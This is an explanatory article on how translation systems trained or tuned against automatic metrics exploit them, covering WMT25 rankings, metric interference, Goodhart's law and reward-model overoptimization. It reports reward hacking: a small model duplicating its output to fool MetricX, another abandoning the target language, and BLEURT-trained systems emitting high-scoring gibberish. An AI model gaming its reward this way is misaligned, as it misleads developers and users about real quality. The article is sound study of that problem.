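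Tencent did test this other version against ten annotators on 651 Chinese–English and English–Chinese translations. It agreed with expert-revised scores on 59.9% of pairs. The annotators averaged 54.7%, though three of them did better than TransRubric. Its scores also varied less across ten runs than scores did across the ten annotators. But ten runs of one judge are more like one person rating the same text ten times, so the smaller variation shows only that TransRubric is consistent.

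## What happens when a system is trained on the metric that grades it?

Once learned metrics agreed with people better than BLEU did, developers began using them to improve translation systems as well as to grade them. People have preferred some of the resulting translations, but optimizing harder for a metric produces translations that score well for reasons unrelated to quality. Even when translations do improve, the metric scores tend to overstate the gain. At WMT25, the system with the best automatic scores in almost every language pair had been trained on metrics closely related to those used in the automatic ranking, and human raters usually ranked other systems higher.

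### Three ways to optimize against a metric

The simplest is re-ranking, or best-of-N sampling, in which a metric that needs no reference picks one of a system's candidate translations.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding makes a similar choice with a metric that does need a reference. Nobody has a human translation of a new text, so each candidate takes a turn as the reference for the others. For a source x, candidates y₁ to y_N and a metric M, the system outputs:

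y* = argmaxᵢ Σⱼ M(x, yᵢ, yⱼ)

The winner is the candidate most similar to the rest, as measured by the metric. If a model makes different mistakes in different candidates, the most typical one probably contains few of them.

Reinforcement learning changes the system itself. Recent work often uses a method called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of translations of the same text and the metric gives each one a reward rₖ. Each translation then gets an "advantage":

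Aₖ = (rₖ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes translations with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Re-ranking and MBR decoding can only choose among translations the system already produces. Reinforcement learning can make the system produce translations it would otherwise almost never produce, so it has far more opportunity to exploit a metric's faults.

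### Early experiments with BLEURT and COMET

*High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2022) used BLEURT for MBR decoding between English and German. Expert raters found the translations better than those from ordinary beam search, but BLEU scores fell, so an evaluation by BLEU alone would have shown the improvement as a decline.

The same year, Amrhein and Sennrich used MBR decoding to search for COMET's weaknesses, in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They found that COMET was not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names, and that extra training on synthetic examples did not fully cure it. An invented example shows how MBR decoding can turn this weakness into an error. Suppose the correct amount is 50 euros, and a metric that ignores numbers gives the first and second candidates a similarity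 of 0.70, the first and third 0.85, and the second and third 0.80:

| Candidate | Average similarity | Average if a wrong number costs 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| He was fined 50 euros yesterday | 0.775 | 0.675 |
| Yesterday he had to pay 50 euros | 0.750 | 0.650 |
| Yesterday he was fined 15 euros | 0.825 | 0.625 |

The third candidate has the most typical wording, so it wins even though its amount is wrong. Even a modest penalty for wrong numbers would put it last.

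In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023), Yan and colleagues trained translation systems directly on several metrics. Systems trained on BLEURT produced "universal translations", absurd sentences that scored highly whatever the reference was. A study from a year earlier had improved translations by using BLEURT only during decoding, to choose among candidates from a competent system. The two studies differ in other ways too, but together they suggest that optimizing against a metric can help at first and do harm later.

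### Training on a metric that ignores the language

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, describe in detail how such training goes wrong. They wanted to improve translation into languages with few human translations, so they needed a reward that works without references. They chose a version of MetricX that takes only the source and the translation as input, and used GRPO to train LLaMAX, an eight-billion-parameter translation model. The metric's input does not specify the target language.

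They then added two checks to the reward. The first gives the minimum score, −25, to any translation in the wrong language. The second matches words in the source with words in the translation, to catch omissions and additions. For a translation in the right language, the full reward is:

r = MetricX score + 20 · F1 of the word matches

These are results for translation out of seven languages. The XCOMET scores include a penalty for writing in the wrong language, and the reference translations average 62 tokens:

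| Reward | Wrong language | Average tokens | spBLEU | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.67% | 83 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX alone | 92.43% | 40 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| MetricX and both checks | 4.44% | 65 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

When trained on MetricX alone, the model nearly stopped translating into the requested language. The failure in the third row is less dramatic but harder to notice. XCOMET rated that version best, while spBLEU fell below its starting value because the model had begun to add material. Liu and colleagues therefore used spBLEU to decide how much weight to give word matches, reasoning that training on one neural metric could inflate scores on others. BLEU and its variants may be useful for this partly because few developers still train on them.

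In a preliminary experiment with a much smaller model, the training exposed a different fault. MetricX works with or without a reference and receives all its texts joined into one input. The small model learned to write every translation twice, and the metric apparently treated the second copy as a reference that the first matched perfectly. The larger models never did this, so testing only those would not have revealed the fault.

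Human annotators compared translations from the final version and the original model in two language pairs. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the new translations in 42% of cases and the old ones in 24%. From English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. So a learned metric can be a useful reward if developers know which outputs exploit it and block them by other means. Next-word training had similarly kept ROUGE-trained summaries readable.

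### The Shy-hunyuan-MT case

*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoRank, the automatic ranking that helped the WMT25 organisers choose systems for human evaluation. For most languages, AutoRank combines five scores. Two come from giving GEMBA prompts to the language models GPT-4.1 and Command A, and three come from the trained metrics MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi. AutoRank rescales each metric's scores, averages them across metrics, and gives the best system a 1.

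Shy-hunyuan-MT, a seven-billion-parameter model from Tencent, got an AutoRank of 1 in 30 of 31 language pairs. *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2025) reports this result and describes how the team trained the models. They used GRPO with two quality rewards: XCOMET-XXL, a larger version of the XCOMET model in AutoRank, and a score from the language model DeepSeek-V3, with prompts adapted from GEMBA. They added a reward for correct terminology, and a penalty for repetition because models tended to repeat themselves late in training. They also used CometKiwi and GEMBA to filter training data. MetricX was the only one of AutoRank's five scores with no closely related metric in this process.

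People rated systems in 16 of the 31 pairs, including 15 of those that Shy-hunyuan-MT had won automatically. Kocmi and colleagues report the results as ranges of ranks, because some systems were too close to separate statistically. These are seven of the 15:

| Direction | Shy-hunyuan-MT's human rank | Its human score | Gemini 2.5 Pro's human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Korean | 1–3 | −2.5 | −2.7 |
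| English–Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| English–Russian | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| English–Chinese | 2–4 | 88.2 | 83.8 |
| English–Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| English–Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 60.6 |

The Korean scores are penalties for errors, so 0 is the best possible. The ranks include the professional human translation as an entry. Shy-hunyuan-MT's range included first place only in Korean and Italian. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher average human score than Shy-hunyuan-MT in 13 of the 15 pairs. The other 15 pairs that Shy-hunyuan-MT won had no human evaluation, so the automatic ranking is the final result for those pairs.

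The system was still strong for its size, as the metrics indicated. Among systems of at most 20 billion parameters with openly released weights, it did best in ten language pairs. But the metrics wrongly ranked it above much larger models in nearly every language pair.

### Was the training to blame?

The organisers say only that the discrepancy "may be due to" the rewards. They note that some other systems that used metrics in training or re-ranking also fell in the human ranking. Nobody submitted a version of Shy-hunyuan-MT without the metric rewards, so the ranking alone can't show whether the rewards caused the discrepancy.

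The English–Czech scores support the organisers' explanation. Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best score on all three trained metrics, with 0.639 on XCOMET against Gemini's 0.574. Both GEMBA judges scored Gemini higher, though one did so by only 0.1 points out of 100. The human raters also preferred Gemini, by 88.7 to 87.1. Laniqo, a system that used MBR decoding and re-ranking, had the second-highest XCOMET score in Czech but ranked 17th to 19th of 20 in the human evaluation. Both GEMBA judges also gave it low scores.

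Tencent's own tests give weaker evidence of the same effect. On English texts from WMT24 translated into many languages, Hunyuan-MT-7B scored 0.8585 on XCOMET-XXL, which was used as a reward in its training, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.8250. In Tencent's human evaluation of Chinese–English translation in both directions, Gemini scored slightly higher, with 3.223 out of 4 against 3.189. However, the human evaluation used different texts and languages from the WMT24 test, and Gemini beat Hunyuan-MT-7B on XCOMET-XXL on another standard test set. In translation between Mandarin and four minority languages, Hunyuan-MT-7B scored higher than Gemini on XCOMET-XXL (0.608 against 0.581) but much lower on CometKiwi, another trained metric (0.416 against 0.542).

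The two lowest-resource languages, Bhojpuri and Maasai, fit this explanation less well. AutoRank used only chrF++ for them, because nobody had established that the other metrics work for these languages. Shy-hunyuan-MT came last of the 19 entries that people rated in Bhojpuri, the only pair where it did not win the automatic ranking. In Maasai it ranked first on chrF++ and sixth in the human evaluation. Tencent does not list chrF++ as a reward, so training on the metric cannot easily explain that gap. Human raters scored every Maasai entry below 10 out of 100, including the human translation, so their ranking may not mean much.

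Other entries show that using metrics this way need not lower human ratings. Algharb, a system with 14 billion parameters, used both MBR decoding and re-ranking. Human raters put it first in English–Chinese, ahead of Shy-hunyuan-MT, and level with Gemini in English–Ukrainian. CommandA-WMT, a version of Cohere's Command A, used preference tuning and MBR decoding. In the eight language pairs where people rated both versions, the tuned one had a better AutoRank in all eight and a better average human score in six. Its human score fell from 86.8 to 85.6 in Czech–German and from 74.0 to 34.6 in Egyptian Arabic.

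### Egyptian Arabic

Many systems translating into Egyptian Arabic wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead, which raters had to score as zero. This is a simpler explanation for Shy-hunyuan-MT's human score of 3.2 than reward exploitation, even though the score looks like the clearest case of it. Among the systems that the organisers added themselves, CommandR7B got 3.7, AyaExpanse-8B got 2.0 and a commercial online service got 1.7, so a system could evidently score this low without training on XCOMET for the competition.

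The trained metrics did not detect the problem. They ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT highest, with 0.388 on XCOMET, while GPT-4.1, the best machine system according to human judgment, got 0.265. The GEMBA prompts do specify the target language, and both judges scored GPT-4.1 above Shy-hunyuan-MT, which still received 75 and 76 out of 100.

The two explanations are compatible. If XCOMET gives Standard Arabic a high score when someone asks for Egyptian Arabic, training on XCOMET would encourage a model to write Standard Arabic. Liu and colleagues saw this happen with whole languages, and Command A's fall after tuning would fit the same pattern. Testing this would require comparing how much Standard Arabic a model wrote before and after the reinforcement learning. Tencent's report does not make this comparison, and its evaluation does not cover Egyptian Arabic separately.

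### Metric interference

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call it metric interference when developers use the same metric, or a related one, both to improve a system and to evaluate it. This problem affected WMT in 2024, when a version of the translation model Tower that used COMET for MBR decoding came first in the automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs, but the human ranking differed.

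To study the effect, they had a smaller Tower model write 20 candidates for each text and chose among them with different metrics. These are scores for English–Chinese, where the effect was strongest:

| Method | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token each time | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 |
| MBR decoding with BLEU | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 |
| MBR decoding with COMET | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 |
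| MBR decoding with BLEURT | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 |

Translations chosen with COMET scored clearly higher on COMET but slightly lower on BLEURT, and those chosen with BLEURT showed the reverse. By an existing rule of thumb, if a new system gains more than one COMET point, people would prefer it more than 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues consider that too optimistic here. Nobody rated these translations, so the gain may be partly real, as it was in the 2022 experiment with BLEURT.

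Choosing translations with COMET and evaluating them with BLEURT doesn't solve the problem. In the other three translation directions tested, translations chosen with either metric also scored well on the other. This could be because the translations were better, or because the metrics learned similar biases from similar data. LLM judges also gave higher ratings to translations they had chosen. When Prometheus 2 chose the translations, its own rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

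The distortion was weaker when metrics only filtered the training data. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model on 80,000 translations from a pool of ten million, chosen at random or by one of three metrics. On each of these metrics, the model trained on that metric's selection scored highest. But filtered data also produced better scores than random data on nearly all the metrics, including BLEU, so the benefit of filtering was probably real, even if the scores couldn't show which filter was best.

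### Can a correction or a mixture restore agreement?

Pombal and colleagues propose MINTADJUST, a correction that replaces the suspect COMET score with a prediction. Using translations that COMET did not influence, they train a model to predict each COMET score from the scores of other metrics. They then apply the model to the system that used COMET. If COMET rates that system's translations higher than expected from the other metrics, the prediction leaves out the excess. The method needs no human ratings, but the other metrics' scores may also be inflated.

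They tested it on the 2024 Tower system, using soft pairwise accuracy for pairs that included it. The last column covers only comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Score | All pairs | Pairs with strong rivals |
|---|---|---|
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| Mixture of four other metrics | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
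| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |

The correction made almost no difference overall, and its gain against strong rivals was tiny, with at most three such rivals in each of the 11 language pairs. The best variant, which used only reference-based metrics and learned from the translations of all the other systems, reached 0.8656. But it was the best of 18 variants on the same test data, so some of its lead may be luck. A simple segment-by-segment average of reference-based metrics had already reached 0.8457, so most of the improvement seems to come from choosing suitable metrics rather than from the correction.

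Combining metrics doesn't reliably fix the problem either. The four-metric mixture in the table agreed with human judgment slightly less than uncorrected COMET did, even though COMET had chosen the translations. A mixture may help more earlier, when the system is choosing its output. Pombal and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kovacs and colleagues, which found that MBR decoding with several metrics agreed better with human judgment than decoding with one.

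AutoRank combined several metrics, and it still favoured Shy-hunyuan-MT. The organisers had included GEMBA partly to reduce the bias towards systems that use re-ranking, but Kocmi and colleagues warned before the human results were in that some participants had already used GEMBA as a reward. Once a metric is public and known to agree with people, developers have good reason to train on it. Combining metrics protects against this only while some of them are not training targets and don't share the faults of those that are.

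Tencent has since changed its reward. *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a language model that scores accuracy, fluency, consistency and cultural appropriateness separately instead of giving one overall score. This could make some faults harder to exploit, but the reward still comes from a model, and another LLM judge may well favor the same kinds of translation.

Re-ranking has moved to LLM judges too. For their WMT26 entry, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, had Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each write eight versions of every translation. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared the versions in pairs, in both orders, and the one with the best record won. They had first tested possible judges on random sets of eight translations from WMT25:

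| Method | Kendall's tau, English–Chinese | Kendall's tau, English–Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, without reasoning | 0.224 | 0.306 |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 0.208 | 0.308 |
| CometKiwi-23-XXL | 0.052 | 0.086 |
| MetricX-24-XXL | 0.023 | 0.064 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the trained metrics fail completely at this task. CometKiwi picked the best of the eight Chinese translations 14.1% of the time, compared with about 12.5% for a random choice. Noisy human ratings must explain part of this low accuracy, but they affect the judges' results as well. Interference may also have contributed, since many WMT25 systems had already used these metrics or related ones to choose translations. The remaining differences between translations would then be mostly ones that the metrics cannot detect.

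The new judge may also be biased. Gemini 3.5 Flash made the final choice between its own best translation and GPT-5.4's, and earlier studies cited by Pombal and colleagues found that language models tend to favour text from their own family. The WMT25 test could not reveal such a bias because Gemini 3.5 Flash had not written any of the translations in it.

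## Why does an unchanged metric lose validity?

A metric's formula can stay the same for twenty years while the systems, the raters and the uses of the score all change. Five kinds of change can lower its agreement with human judgment, and each leaves different evidence:

| Cause | What happens | Evidence that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower range of quality | Outputs become more alike in quality | The correlation falls, but the metric's typical error stays the same size |
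| New kinds of output | Systems start to write differently | The metric agrees with people within each kind of output but not between kinds |
| Selection on the metric's errors | Developers keep the outputs with the highest scores | Quality rises, but by less than the score suggests |
| Exploitation of blind spots | Optimization finds outputs that the metric badly overrates | Quality falls while the score rises |
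| New human standards or references | Raters, instructions or references change | Agreement changes even on the same outputs |

Several of these usually happen at once, so a falling correlation is not enough to tell them apart.

### A narrower range of quality

Correlation depends on how much the outputs differ as well as on how accurate the metric is. Suppose metric scores x and human scores y both have an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of r. If the relation is a straight line, then:

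y = rx + e

Here e is the part of the human score that the metric misses, and its variance is 1 − r². Now suppose the weak systems disappear, and the standard deviation of the metric scores shrinks to u. The covariance of x and y becomes ru², and the variance of y becomes 1 − r² + r²u². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the new correlation:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If r is 0.90 and u is 0.3, the correlation falls to about 0.53. The metric is as accurate as before, since the standard deviation of e is still 0.44, but the differences it has to detect are smaller. Conversely, a wider range of systems can raise a correlation of 0.53 to 0.90, much as outlying systems inflated BLEU's agreement with human judgment in some early validations.

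Figures from Fomicheva and Specia (2019), in *Taking MT Evaluation Metrics to Extremes*, make it possible to test the formula. They took 3,360 machine translations into English from WMT's 2016 round, each rated by up to 15 people, and split them at the median human score. If human scores follow a normal distribution, each half keeps about 60% of the original spread. The formula applies equally to a split by human score, and gives these predictions:

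| Metric | All translations | Predicted for each half | Worse half | Better half | Better half without exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meteor | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| chrF | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| BLEU | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.36 |

The last column leaves out translations identical to the reference, which these metrics always score correctly. For chrF, the narrower range then accounts for nearly the whole drop. But all three metrics fell short of the prediction on the worse half, BLEU by a wide margin. One of the bad translations, "And Washington also angry", got a BLEU score of 0.07. Another, which left half of its sentence in Turkish, got 0.05, although people rated it much lower. BLEU couldn't distinguish them because neither had enough matches with its reference.

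Raters also agreed less about bad translations. Two raters' scores for the same translation differed by an average of 34 points out of 100 if the translation's average score was below 50, and by 24 points otherwise. Some of the extra drop therefore comes from disagreement between the human raters.

Fomicheva and Specia found that metrics do best on good translations, at least for single sentences that were good by the standards of 2016. Many researchers had assumed the opposite, because a good translation can differ from the reference in wording. The finding makes it more likely that metrics correlated poorly with human judgment among the top systems at WMT19 partly because those systems were so close in quality. A developer choosing between two such systems still needs a more accurate metric, but not because the old one has deteriorated.

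### New kinds of output

A metric can be accurate within each of two kinds of output and still score one kind too low relative to the other, as BLEU did when it underrated the rule-based system Systran. A narrower range of quality would make comparisons between the two kinds less reliable, but it would not consistently bias them toward one kind.

A new kind of output can also raise a metric's agreement with human judgment. Fomicheva and Specia compared metrics on statistical and neural translations from English into Latvian, using the same 20,738 source segments for both. BLEU's correlation with translators' ratings was 0.40 for the statistical system and 0.46 for the neural one. The neural translations were slightly worse on average, so higher quality cannot explain the stronger correlation.

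The researchers point instead to the kinds of mistakes each system made. In a sample with marked errors, word order accounted for 10% of the statistical system's errors but only 4% of the neural system's, while mistranslated words rose from 8% to 21%. Comparing a translation with a reference is better at catching a wrong word than an awkward sentence. This explanation is plausible, but if the neural translations also varied more in quality, that alone would have raised the correlation.

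### Selection on the metric's errors

Neither of these causes requires anyone to optimize against the metric. People usually call the effects of such optimization Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. The better-known wording came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

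The mildest form of the law follows from simple statistics. Suppose a system writes 100 versions of a text, and a developer keeps the one with the highest metric score. Suppose also that the metric and true quality are jointly normal, each with a standard deviation of 1, and correlate at 0.5. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Because the correlation is 0.5, the chosen version's expected quality is only half as far above average, or about 1.25 standard deviations.

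The rest of the gain is error, because choosing the highest score favours texts the metric happens to overrate. Anyone who took the score for quality would think the system had improved twice as much as it had. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this "regressional" Goodhart and consider it unavoidable with any inexact metric.

Under these assumptions, stronger selection never does harm. Choosing the highest-scoring of 10,000 versions would raise the score by 3.85 and quality by 1.93. As selection gets stronger, the correlation between the metric and quality among the top scorers falls towards zero, but extremely slowly.

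### What makes quality fall?

Quality falls only if the metric's errors follow a different pattern among the highest scores than elsewhere. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three further mechanisms that can cause this.

In "extremal" Goodhart, optimization leads to cases unlike those in which people observed the relationship between the metric and the goal. The metric may be a simplification that works only for ordinary cases, or the relationship may change, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speed it was built for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to extrapolating beyond the data and describes it as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart.

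In "causal" Goodhart, someone raises the metric in a way that does not affect the goal, like a teacher who changes pupils' grades without teaching them anything. In "adversarial" Goodhart, other people use the metric to pursue their own aims. The usual example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras, though the story may be a legend.

Real cases can combine these mechanisms. The small translation model that learned to write everything twice had no aims of its own, and training led it to outputs that MetricX had not been built to judge. A company that trains on a public metric to win a ranking is closer to the adversarial mechanism, even if it believes its translations are improving.

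Even a very rare fault can reverse progress. Take the metric from the best-of-100 example, but suppose that one output in 10,000 is gibberish that scores higher than any ordinary text and lies 5 standard deviations below average quality:

| Versions to choose from | Score gain without the fault | Quality gain without the fault | Quality gain with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
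| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | −2.45 |

A validation study with 1,000 random outputs would have a 90% chance of containing no gibberish, so it would probably report the same correlation for the faulty metric as for the sound one. BLEURT's "universal translations" were a fault of this kind, which researchers found by training systems on the metric.

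*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats the problem more generally, modeling the metric as the goal plus an error. It distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimization is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. If the error is independent of the goal, the outcome depends on the tails of their distributions, meaning how common extreme values are in each. Among top scorers, the correlation between metric and goal only weakens if errors are normally distributed, but it can become negative if the error has a heavy enough tail, so that huge errors are rare but not negligible.

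In such cases, a high overall correlation offers little protection. By their rule of thumb, a metric that correlates with the goal at 0.99 may do harm if people use it to select less than the top 14% of candidates. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. It calls the normal case "benign", because quality keeps rising even as the correlation disappears, and uses "strong" only for cases in which quality sinks to its minimum. In its example of a strong case, the largest errors tend to occur on the worst outputs. Average quality among outputs that score above m then shrinks in proportion to 1/mᵇ⁻¹, where a larger b means a lighter tail. Lighter tails therefore make quality fall faster here, the opposite of what one might expect from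 the earlier work. The effect on quality depends on which outputs have large errors, as well as on how common those errors are.

### Measuring the rise and fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a language model is optimized more strongly against a reward model. This would have required a huge number of human judgments, so they replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons. Finally, they optimized a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

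They measured the strength of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized and the original language model. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 1.9 for n = 100 and 3.2 for n = 60,000. These curves fitted the gold score R, which starts at 0:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets the rate at which it declines. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it returns to that value at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

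If the proxies' errors had been normally distributed and independent of quality, the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score. It fell, so such errors can't be the whole explanation. The researchers think β mostly reflects extremal Goodhart, in which answers become less and less like those the proxy was trained on.

Larger proxies had a smaller β and reached higher peaks. More training data also helped, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. When the language model being optimized had 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, it gained less because it started out better, but it peaked at about the same distance. Penalizing the distance from the original model worked no better than stopping early.

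The study's main weakness is that it used a gold model in place of human judges. The gold model and the proxies were built on the same family of language models, so they may share faults that people would notice. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen the rise and fall with human judges, so that pattern is not in doubt. But Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might fail for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, though they did not think their own models could.

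### What later work changed

Some later methods train a language model on human preferences directly, without a separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality, measured by GPT-4's preferences, showed the same rise and fall with these methods. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these results. Correcting for the length of the answers did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

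Gao and colleagues had not found a clear rule for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. The achievable gain grows roughly as:

√min(ln M, K)

Here M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K exceeds about ln M, further optimization doesn't help and may do harm. More data raises this limit only slowly. By this formula, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons would increase the achievable gain by about 12%. The rule fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model very well. Aouad and colleagues liken optimizing against the proxy to picking the best of many draws from a normal distribution using noisy comparisons, much like the best-of-100 example.

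Fresh human feedback can delay the decline. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the optimization into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd ln k to the final gold score. Each round therefore adds less than the one before. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

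A metric that does better in validation can still be worse for training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained LLM judges to compare short stories, then used the judges' preferences to train story-writing models. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered immediately produced better writers, according to the same gold model.

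In one case, training raised a reasoning judge's accuracy from 60% to 83%. The writer trained with the improved judge peaked at an Elo rating of 803, based on wins in head-to-head comparisons, and then fell to 501. A writer trained for just as long with the original judge finished at 542.

The two kinds of judge were trained by different methods, so the result may not be due to reasoning. The gold model also answered without reasoning first, which could favour judges of the same type, and a small follow-up with another judge was inconclusive. Still, the result agrees with what Cer and colleagues found when they tuned translation systems to different metrics. Agreement on a fixed set of outputs is weak evidence that a metric will stay valid once a system is trained on it.

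### New standards and new references

To show that human judgment has changed, researchers have to keep the outputs and the metric fixed. In one case reported by Fomicheva and Specia, two people rated a set of Chinese–English translations for both how much of the meaning each one kept and how fluent it was. Meteor correlated at 0.45 with the ratings for meaning and 0.26 with those for fluency. If an evaluation campaign switched from rating meaning to rating fluency, Meteor would seem to have become much worse.

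In the other case, only the reference changed. Translators rated 2,525 French–English machine translations by how much editing they needed. Meteor correlated at 0.28 with these ratings when it used an independent human translation as the reference, but at 0.74 when it used a corrected version of the machine translation. BLEU's correlation rose from 0.26 to 0.73. The corrected version keeps whatever was acceptable, so nearly every difference between it and the machine translation is something the translator thought needed fixing. Using corrected machine output as the reference can therefore make a metric look better without any change to its formula.

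Fomicheva and Specia also found that the metrics that did best on one kind of human judgment mostly did best on the others. Where this holds, changing the standard should do little harm to the choice of metric. It did not hold at WMT22, where the ranking of metrics nearly reversed between bilingual raters and crowd workers.

### Can rankings survive inflated scores?

Inflated scores would matter less if they still ranked systems correctly. Moritz Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) makes the case that they do. For years, researchers competed on the same public test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy on one set of images does not carry over to another, but the ranking of the models largely does. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything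 but size. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

This is good evidence that heavy use of a test set need not ruin its rankings. But an image benchmark counts correct labels, so testing on new labeled images will reveal whether a model has merely adapted to the old ones. Testing a translation system on new source texts will not reveal that it has learned to exploit a metric if the same metric scores the translations.

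Rankings can also go wrong without any exploitation of the metric, if some competitors use it to select outputs more heavily than others do. Suppose a metric equals quality plus an independent error, and correlates with quality at 0.5. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, the metric has a standard deviation of 2. A system that outputs the version with the highest metric score out of 100 gains about 5 points on the metric and 1.25 in quality. A rival that improves every translation by 2 points, without using the metric, gains 2 points on both. The metric then puts the first system 3 points ahead, although the rival is better by 0.75. If both systems had started from the same quality and selected equally heavily, the metric would have ranked them correctly. This may have happened at WMT25, where competitors did not all use metrics to the same extent.

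Hardt recognizes a similar problem in language models, which may have seen very different amounts of material resembling a test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) report in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* that benchmarks rank the same models in contradictory ways, even when they aim to measure similar skills. Their remedy is to give every model the same fine-tuning for a benchmark before testing it. This equalizes preparation, but it would not remove an automatic metric's blind spots, which some systems might exploit more than others.

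Hardt names two more situations in which rankings become unreliable. When a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a few weak models can change the order of the best ones. And when a model is at least as good as the LLM judge that evaluates it, statistical methods can use human labels to correct the judge's bias, but even the best of these methods can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

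## Have interpretability measures already gone through this?

Interpretability researchers try to explain why a model produces an output and what its internal parts represent. An explanation might be a label for one part of the model, a list of related words, or a text with the important words highlighted. Explanations can reveal that a model is right for the wrong reason. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, mention a skin cancer detector that may rely on surgical markings on the skin. But nobody has a record of a model's true reasoning, so researchers can't check an explanation against it. Asking people to judge explanations is slow, and a new method may produce thousands of them. Researchers therefore want automatic scores, as they did for translation.

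Interpretability researchers have used automatic scores for years in two areas, topic models and the highlighting of important words. The standard score for topics had a history much like BLEU's, but the scores for highlighted words never had a comparable validation.

### The word intrusion test

A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. Each topic gives every word a probability, and each document is a mixture of topics. Readers usually see only a topic's most probable words. If these are "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting", the topic seems to be about art. Political scientists and literary scholars use such topics to sort large collections of text.

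Researchers used to compare topic models mainly by held-out likelihood, which carries the same information as perplexity. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested whether the topics also made sense to people. They took a topic's five most probable words and added an "intruder", a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another. People saw the six words in random order and picked the one that didn't belong. "Apple" is easy to spot among "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and "cow". With "car", "teacher", "platypus", "agile", "blue" and "Zaire", people can only guess.

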